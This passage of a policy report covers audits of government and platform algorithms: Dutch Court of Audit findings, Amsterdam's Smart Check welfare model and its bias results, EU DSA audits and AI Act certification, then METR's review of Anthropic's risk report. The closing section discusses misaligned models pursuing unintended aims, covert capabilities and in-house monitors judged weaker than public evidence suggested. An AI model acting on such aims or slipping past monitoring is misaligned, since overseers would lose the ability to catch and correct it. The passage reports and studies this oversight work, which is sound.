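| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed | |
| Assesses claims for Covid business support | Failed | Control over staff access |
| Assesses claims for housing benefit | Failed | Control over staff access |
| Assesses claims for state pensions | Failed | Control over staff access |
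| Predicts where and when crime will occur | Failed | No bias check or privacy assessment |
| Searches for earlier registrations of migrants | Failed | No clear agreements with the supplier |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | Agency could not check the supplier's algorithm |

The Court had mainly checked whether organisations controlled their risks, so an algorithm could fail without the Court having found biased decisions. Most of the organisations had never tested for bias, so neither they nor the Court could rule it out. The Court had picked algorithms it thought likely to have problems, so the six failures can't be used to estimate how many government algorithms would fail. The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple.

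The Court can do this work without an invitation. Under the Dutch constitution, the government appoints the Court's members from a list drawn up by the lower house of parliament, and they serve until retirement. The Government Accounts Act gives the Court the right to inspect ministries' records, so a ministry can't restrict access by contract, as a company can with an auditor it hires. Auditees may comment on a draft, but the Court decides what the final report contains. Several of the nine organisations disputed the Court's conclusions. The Court adopted the report on 13 May, according to its letter to parliament (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), and published it five days later.

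Legal access is of little use when the agency doesn't have the information. The office responsible for passport photos had outsourced its algorithm without clear terms. It did not know which features of a photo the software used, so it could not show that the software treated people of different backgrounds equally.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which published *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), can't order an agency to switch off an algorithm. The state secretary for digitisation, the junior minister who answered for the government, promised to fix the shortcomings. She also asked the departments' own technology and privacy officers whether the six algorithms were safe to use in the meantime. They said yes, and she accepted their assurances. In the report, the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly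 worrying" and urged the responsible minister to step in.

A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, cited the poor control over access in six of the nine algorithms when proposing a motion on government data. The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) later tested a police system called iTrechter against 48 risks from the same framework, in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its May 2026 report on the justice ministry. iTrechter searches data from sensors such as number plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime, and officers then decide which cars to stop.

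The police at least partly controlled most of the risks. For instance, a prosecutor must approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not done the privacy assessment that the law requires, which was also missing for their crime prediction system in 2022. The highway team the Court studied also didn't record what its hits led to, so nobody could say how often iTrechter had helped catch a criminal or caused an innocent driver to be stopped. In June 2026 parliament's digital affairs committee sent the Court written questions about its latest audits. The questions appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

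The Dutch arrangement therefore provides accountability in the sense used earlier, because a named minister must answer to a parliament that can impose consequences. But after four years of reports and questions, the police still did not always do a compulsory assessment.

### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial check and send fewer people to investigators while catching a higher share of the applications with errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

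The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, their previous benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid characteristics that might stand in for them, such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that lets people see how much each characteristic adds to the score.

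Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been unfairly suspicious of some group, the model could reproduce that bias. The training data were also unrepresentative of real applications, because staff had labelled more than half of these past cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

### Four ways to measure bias

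Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the Smart Check model. Lighthouse, a newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms in several countries, studied the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
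| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups.

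The city's choice of measure was defensible, but a model can be fair by that measure and still flag innocent non-Dutch applicants more often than innocent Dutch ones. The figures in the table imply that staff considered about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others worth investigating. Suppose a corrected model wrongly flags 10 per cent of each group, which the city would count as fair. Those errors all fall on innocent applicants, who make up 53 per cent of the Dutch group but only 40 per cent of the non-Dutch group. An innocent Dutch applicant would then have a 19 per cent chance of being flagged, and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 25 per cent chance. When groups differ in this way, no correction can make both measures equal across the groups unless the model wrongly flags nobody. The difference between the groups may itself come from biased caseworkers, since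 the city admitted that its labels were partly subjective.

The model initially wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Afterwards, the two groups' rates of wrongful flags were almost the same. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

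The city had not tried to correct any other kind of bias. Lighthouse found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, a bias the city had never tested for, and that the reweighting made it worse.

### What the reviewers and the recipients said

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, disapproved and warned in a letter that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to find.

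The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others that advised the city on welfare. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its comments, the city used fewer characteristics and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

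The 3 per cent figure isn't decisive, because Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt later. But the Participation Council had asked whether the city should do this at all, and testing for bias can't resolve that question. The council had no power to stop the project, and the city went ahead. Amsterdam's elected councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, after years of work. A page on Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, says that the Participation Council "provided valuable input", although the council had asked the city to stop.

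### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the City of Amsterdam used Smart Check on real applications, almost 1,600 over the whole pilot. The city had said in its public register entry that it would decide afterwards whether the new method was better for its citizens.

| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch people more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
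| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| After reweighting | About equal | Still wrongly flagged men more often |
| Live pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch people more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

The model also failed at its main purpose. It sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off score was too low, probably because a large share of the training cases had been worth investigating. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it because there were so few applications.

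Accounts of the pilot differ on whether it allowed a direct comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications at the same time, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process. If Lighthouse is right, the city couldn't tell whether caseworkers would have shown the same pattern that summer.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the elected city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias".

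### Did the safeguards work?

On an optimistic reading, this went far better than the childcare benefits case, because the city tested its model in practice, found that it didn't work and stopped after a few months. The bias tests also produced results that nobody had predicted, including the reversal, and the city had measured its caseworkers' bias for comparison, which few governments do.

Critics argue that the city spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte, to reach a conclusion that benefit recipients had already given it in March 2022 after three meetings. The faulty model also led to investigations of real applicants during the pilot.

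Both are partly right, but the safeguards did not contribute equally. The official approvals seem to have done little, since every reviewer who gave one approved a model that then failed. The city stopped Smart Check because it took the results of a live test seriously and an official expected elected councillors to question him about them. The recipients were right that the city should not use the model, but they couldn't have known which groups it would treat unfairly. If the city had let the recipients or the elected council decide in 2022 whether profiling every applicant was acceptable, it might have avoided the pilot.

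When the city stopped, it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. It left this finding unaddressed, promising a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponing it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said its members had always known that the old system discriminated.

### Repeating this for hundreds of algorithms

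Outsiders know this much about Smart Check because the city was unusually cooperative. When Lighthouse filed a public records request in 2023, the city immediately handed over the code and documents. Privacy law kept it from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real records, and the journalists received only the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement was the first of its kind, as far as its reporters know.

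This arrangement could work for other public bodies, but it depends on trusting the auditee to run the tests properly. Lighthouse saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier results, and some new figures differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. A public auditor with a legal right to inspect the records could run such tests itself.

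The analysis took Lighthouse eight months. In October 2024 the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the central government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). At eight months each, one team would need almost 290 years to examine them all. The Court examined nine systems in its 2022 audit. At nine a year, it would need 48 years for all 433, or 13 for the 120 in regular use. These figures don't include municipal systems like Smart Check.

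The Court could start with the systems that affect the most people. The housing benefit rules it examined are part of a system that calculates €15.8 billion a year for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer. The Court's framework is public, so agencies can apply it themselves and leave the Court to check their work. But someone has to decide which systems deserve the most attention, and agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the 433 systems.

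The national algorithm register should help outsiders choose, but only 5 per cent of those systems, about 22, were in it. Even with many entries, the register would therefore be a poor guide to how many algorithms the government uses. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group that de Zwart used to lead, calls for compulsory registration in its report *AVG Onderzoek* (2025). It also wants municipalities to publish their impact assessments, and rejects the argument that doing so would reveal sensitive information.

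Consulting affected people takes comparatively little time. The Participation Council needed three meetings to reach its view of Smart Check, and a similar group could probably consider several systems a year. But officials would have to be willing to hear the group reject a system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary of research on what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions, reports that even a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

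Such a group also needs some protection from the government it advises. Two or three weeks after Groot Wassink ended the pilot, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the municipality repealed the rules that had established it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The repeal may have had nothing to do with Smart Check. Under the rules for a later Advisory Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the executive fills half the seats on the committee that nominates replacement members, and former members of the Participation Council may not join.

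## European Union audits of online platforms and certification of AI systems

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires outside audits of about two dozen of the largest online platforms, which choose and pay their own auditors. The EU's AI Act covers far more systems but mostly lets their makers do the checking, and requires outside checks for only a small share of them.

### How the platform audits work

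The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These include Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Booking.com and Wikipedia. Every year, each service must assess its "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. Article 37 requires each service to have an independent firm audit whether it has met these and dozens of other duties. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the idea of independent audits to long-standing doubts about the figures that platforms publish about themselves.

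The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they include none of the four changes that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report honestly.

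The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The European Commission's rules for these audits require a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend fixes. The platform then has a month to reply with an audit implementation report, in which it either accepts each recommendation or explains why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish both the audit and its reply but may redact confidential parts.

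A negative opinion carries no penalty. Penalties are up to the Commission, the EU's executive, and few AI auditors have reported to anyone with as much power. As Peers (2026) summarises in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission can demand information, open an investigation, accept binding promises, or find a breach, order changes and impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

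### What two rounds of audits found

Companies published the first audits in late 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares them with the second round. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the audits are portrayed, but anyone can check its counts against the reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
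| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties that were positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most services failed even though auditors faulted them on few duties, because a service judged on many duties is likely to fail at least one. If each of 75 duties had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, a service would avoid any negative conclusions only about once in a hundred times. The overall grade is therefore nearly useless for telling services apart. Auditors also assign it inconsistently. X, formerly Twitter, got a negative overall opinion in 2025 because its auditor had left so many duties unjudged, while Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason. The only fully positive opinion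 went to Stripchat, a pornography site that the Commission had begun investigating that year over the protection of minors.

The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must tell them its decision and how to challenge it. In 2025 auditors gave 43 per cent of services a negative conclusion on this duty, up from 15 per cent. Auditors also faulted 23 per cent of services for slow handling of reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports are supposed to get priority. These duties have deadlines and leave records, which makes them easier to audit. On the vaguer duty to reduce systemic risks, auditors gave 9 per cent of services a negative conclusion and reached no conclusion about another 17 per cent.

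By 1 December 2026 companies had published part of the third round of reports under the Digital Services Act. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that generative AI now appears throughout the risk assessments. Google, for instance, added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images easier to produce, but treated them mostly as made elsewhere and posted on X, although the Commission is investigating images made by X's own chatbot, Grok. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive them to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

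### What the auditors left out

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and thought they were not very ambitious. An auditor has to work out what a law requires to decide whether a platform complies with it, but the accounting firm EY agreed in its contract with Meta to give no opinions on legal interpretation and to let Meta define ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content. Facebook's definition starts at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours in the country concerned. EY reported this definition without saying whether it was good enough.

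A second example concerns the rule that very large platforms must offer at least one version of their feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook didn't save this choice, so users had to keep selecting it again. EY raised no objection. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice last. The ruling was interim and Meta said it would appeal, but it suggests that an auditor might have found the problem by using the product for a few hours.

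Holznagel also found little sign that auditors had tested the platforms at scale, for example by submitting many reports and timing the responses. For systemic risks, they mostly checked that the company had followed a procedure. EY's audit of YouTube expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG reports that negative conclusions about recommender systems fell to zero in 2025. However, the duties it counted concern what platforms disclose about their recommendations and whether they offer an alternative, so a platform could meet them and still recommend dangerous diets to teenagers.

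In its audit of Facebook, EY deliberately gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the Commission was investigating the company's compliance with them and might hold evidence that EY hadn't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. He thinks the firms fear being sued if the Commission later disagrees with them.

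The law lets auditors leave something out if they explain why they could not audit it. But EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so it is unclear what stopped EY from doing the audit. Auditors of company accounts never have all the evidence either. The practice also means that there is no audit where a regulator already suspects a problem.

### X, its two auditors and the Commission

One firm, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry's guidance. It audited X between March and August 2024 with a team of ten. Its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) reported, among other things, that X seemed to apply its rules differently to accounts that were "verified" or had many followers. Albert found that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. X had not properly assessed how its recommendations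 and advertising affected those risks. It told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It treated this policy purely as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up might also be a risk.

X replied formally to the audit in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). According to Albert, X declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk because the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group.

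BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties. BDO gave no conclusion on ten of them, citing the Commission's investigation. For 14 more, nothing had happened during the period that would let it test X's conduct, so it looked only at how X had designed its procedures. The remaining 51 were positive or positive with comments. On 5 December 2025, within weeks of the report's publication, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking three rules:

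| Rule | Breach found by the Commission | BDO's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25(1), deceptive design | The blue tick misled users about who was verified | None |
| Article 39, public archive of adverts | The archive was not properly searchable or reliable | None |
| Article 40(12), researchers' access to public data | X put obstacles in researchers' way | None |

The audits can't have prompted this case, because the European Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023, three months before FTI started work (*Commission Decision*, 2025). X cited the conclusions of its independent audit to defend its advert archive, but the Commission still found a breach. So hiring a lenient auditor protects a company less than it might hope.

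Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and many experts on company audits recommend it. Pornhub also stayed with FTI after a bad result. But X needed no one's approval to switch from FTI to BDO, and it could have known from the industry's published guidance that BDO would probably say nothing about the duties on which FTI had criticised X.

In the first round of audits, KPMG gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, had met its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching those duties, as Corder (2026) reported in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. Another marketplace, Temu, had already received a €200 million fine for similar breaches. KPMG notes that Temu had not published any audit by December 2025.

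### Researchers as a check on platforms and auditors

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers check the same platforms without being hired by them. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including some at non-profit organisations, can get data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyse. "Vetted" researchers can also request internal data, such as records of what a platform recommended to whom.

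To get internal data, a researcher applies through an online portal to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks or measures against them. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a request and explains the reasons for it. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

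This also puts pressure on auditors. Under the Commission's rules, they must test an algorithm when they have "reasonable doubts" about it, and outside evidence can create such doubts. Suppose an auditor accepts a platform's claim that it rarely recommends videos about extreme dieting to children. A researcher with the recommendation records could publish a study showing otherwise, and next year's auditor would find it much harder to accept the platform's claim without testing it.

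Researchers' access to platform data under Article 40 is still mostly a promise. The detailed rules for internal data date only from July 2025, and researchers have struggled to get public data. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* notes that the obstacles undermined research into several systemic risks. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were also breaking the rule on access to public data. Auditors gave no negative conclusions on Article 40 that year.

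Journalists without a research post can't be vetted, so the newsroom that examined Amsterdam's welfare model would probably not qualify for access to platforms' internal data. *Addressing the regulatory gap* calls for the EU to extend this access to investigative journalists and campaign groups. The Commission refused to consider releasing the blacked-out parts of X's risk assessment, and the EU's complaints watchdog ruled against it, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

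### How a high-risk AI system gets its certificate

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk AI system meets the legal requirements, before the system goes on sale. EU law treats lifts and pacemakers somewhat similarly. Two groups of AI systems count as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The second is AI used for listed purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

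Take a company in Lyon that sells software for ranking job applicants. It would go through these steps:

1. It decides whether the software is high-risk. A system in a listed area can escape if it does only a narrow preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, so this one is high-risk.
2. It sets up a quality management system and writes technical documentation. This has to cover the risks, the training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.
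3. It checks its own quality system, its own documentation, and whether it really designed the software the way the documents describe.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and kettles, and enters the system in an EU database.
5. It monitors the software in use and reports serious incidents to the authorities. If it makes a substantial change, it repeats the assessment.

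No outsider looks at the software at any point before it goes on sale. A public authority may inspect it later and can demand the documents, the training data and, if necessary, the source code. For other systems the procedure differs:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, welfare, credit and most other listed uses | The maker |
| Biometrics, if the maker fully follows official European standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
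| Biometrics, if there are no such standards or the maker follows only some of them | A notified body |
| The same biometric systems, if the police or immigration authorities will use them | A public authority in place of the notified body |
| AI in a medical device that already needs a notified body | The notified body, under the rules for medical devices |

A notified body examines the maker's quality system and documentation, and can have full access to the training and test data. It may look inside the model only after trying all other reasonable means and finding them insufficient. This is better access than New York's hiring auditors can count on, but the maker chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years. If the maker describes in advance how a system will change as it learns, those changes don't require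 a new assessment.

According to the preamble to the AI Act, the law relies on makers and limits the role of professional certifiers at first because certifiers have experience with product safety but little with the other kinds of risk. The number of systems is another reason. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. Even 5 per cent would mean thousands of systems, many of which change several times a year.

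Self-assessment can keep up with the number of AI systems because each maker assesses its own. But it also means that many of the systems this report has described as going wrong get the least outside scrutiny. Amsterdam could have assessed Smart Check itself. Makers of hiring software can also assess their own systems, though the AI Act requires them to examine their data for bias, which is more than New York requires of vendors. A company that decides in the first step that its system isn't high-risk avoids the remaining checks. It must still record its reasons and register the system, so regulators at least have a list to look through, unlike in New York.

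### Later dates and too few certifiers

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, before most of these rules took effect. The rules for the eight listed areas now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One main reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had not finished the standards that makers are supposed to follow. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are largely exempt until their makers significantly change the design, which gives the company in Lyon a reason to launch before 2 December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterward.

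Another worry was that there would be too few notified bodies. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that approve them, and many missed the deadline. A shortage of notified bodies had already delayed the certification of medical devices. When stricter rules for devices took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had approval to certify under them. Queues grew until the EU feared that hospitals would run out of devices, and in 2023 it gave makers of existing products until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates. Many AI medical products will need the same certifiers, who will also have to understand machine learning.

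If the AI Act had required a notified body to assess every high-risk system, the queue for assessment would have been far longer. Self-assessment may have been the only way to start on time, though even with it the EU did not. But the law has no schedule for moving more systems to outside assessors as the number of assessors grows. The Commission may propose such a move, and makers would have good reason to object.

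### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

The models behind chatbots don't go through conformity assessment, because they have no single purpose to assess. Their developers have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has this risk. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

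The code asks a developer to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model alongside its own staff. Evaluators need enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 working days for most evaluations. After release, the developer should also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need that last version because safety training can hide what a model knows, as it did with the model that refused five hundred questions.

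A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. The developer judges who is qualified, at least at first. Its report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the public may see only a summary. The AI Office can run its own evaluations or appoint experts to do so, a kind of check that the DSA's auditors have never really faced.

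ChatGPT will soon be subject to both kinds of scrutiny. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties from the end of December 2026. OpenAI will then have to hire an auditor for ChatGPT under the Act, and can choose an accounting firm.

### A market for large firms

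Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, predicted before the first reports came out that accounting firms would dominate DSA audits. The DSA requires an opinion with "reasonable assurance", a term from accounting, but leaves the methods and much of the measuring to the auditor and the platform. They argued that firms that have given such assurance for a century can claim to know what it means, and newcomers can't easily contradict them. The Commission also added a sentence to its final rules, absent from the draft, clarifying that a company's financial auditor may do its DSA audit.

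The platform then chooses an auditor from the bidders. If they use different benchmarks, it can choose the one whose benchmark is easiest to meet. An accounting firm may earn far more from handling the same client's accounts than from this audit, and so be reluctant to upset the client. Smaller specialists can do the technical work, but as subcontractors they will want to be hired again. Terzis and colleagues expected auditors to turn open questions about society into checklists, and to avoid the remaining questions by using the clause on things they "could not" audit.

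Much of this came true. By Albert's count, EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits. Platforms supplied definitions, auditors checked procedures, and the clause was used heavily. Their doubt that a large firm would readily publish a negative report on Meta or Google holds up less well. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every first-round audit except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. The firms were willing to criticise their clients, mainly where the rule was clear.

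Arguably, only large firms can do these audits. An auditor has to examine dozens of duties in a few months, sample moderation decisions in many of the EU's 24 official languages, and repeat it all every year. It also needs liability insurance. University departments aren't set up for that, and campaign groups would struggle to sign a confidentiality agreement with a company they criticise in public.

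The claim that only large firms can do these audits has some merit, but the record doesn't fully support it. FTI needed ten people to audit X, though it is an international consulting firm with thousands of staff to draw on. Holistic AI, a start-up, audited Wikipedia. Neither example proves that small teams could audit all 23 services, and Wikipedia is a much simpler business than Google. Size explains why large firms collect the evidence, but not why the companies they audit should define the standard. The Commission could define it and leave the collection of evidence to the accountants. It has started to do so with its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own procedures with those guidelines.

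### What an affected person can demand

The DSA gives users fairly strong rights when a platform removes their post or account. The platform must give reasons and handle a complaint free of charge. If that fails, the user can go to an approved dispute body, which normally decides within 90 days. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. Users can also complain to their national regulator and claim compensation for losses.

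None of this gives them a say in the audit. They can read the published version, but they can't question the auditor, see what the company blacked out or demand that the platform follow a recommendation. Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a very large platform for breaking the DSA. The Amsterdam case about Facebook's feed shows that a national court may be willing to hear such a claim, at least from an organisation with lawyers.

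The AI Act gives people fewer rights, and most of them start only in December 2027. A rejected job applicant in Lyon should learn that the employer used a high-risk system. If the decision was based on the system's output and significantly affects her, she can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. She can complain to the authority that supervises such products, but the Act doesn't entitle her to a remedy from that authority. She can look up the software in the EU database and find that its maker has declared it compliant, but she has no right to see the assessment. An applicant in New York might get no explanation but find a published ratio for her group, which the applicant in Lyon might not have.

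## Outside reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, like the software company in Lyon, assesses its own AI systems. It publishes a redacted version of the assessment, but it has also let reviewers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) read the internal version and comment on it publicly. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

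One part of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that, as of July, there was little risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.

The argument has eight numbered claims. Some concern what the models can do, such as the claim that they probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious damage unnoticed. Others concern what the models are inclined to do. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that they have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, and bases this on its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its tests. A third group concerns safeguards, such as software that monitors what the models do inside the company. Anthropic is less confident about these, and thinks they would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if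 a model were thoroughly misaligned.

Any one of these reasons would be enough if it were certain. For example, a model that can't do much damage is safe even if it is hostile and nobody is watching it. A reviewer therefore has to work out which reason the conclusion depends on.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report, without the access to Anthropic's offices and tools that METR staff got later. It would probably rank low on the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

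METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Several of them have given METR access to their models and tokens, the units companies use to meter language model use. Anthropic therefore did not pay a fee, but it wrote the claim, agreed to the reviewer, supplied all the evidence and could have stopped publication.

### Why METR agreed

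The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

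This result is much less comforting than "METR agrees that the risk is low", because of all the reasons for thinking a model safe, limited capability is the most likely to stop being true. The review came out on 20 October but covered July's models, and Anthropic's chief executive had written in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods also affects how strong the evidence from its next report can be. Suppose those methods would lead it to report a low risk 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and 70 per cent of the time when it isn't. Someone who thought before reading the report that the risk was as likely to be low as not should be only 58 per cent confident afterwards that it is low.

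### The examples that the public can't see

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Readers of the public version can't check this judgement because, without the examples, they can't tell how serious or typical the failures were. METR might have read too much into a few unusual cases, or the examples might be so bad that any reader would have been more alarmed than METR was.

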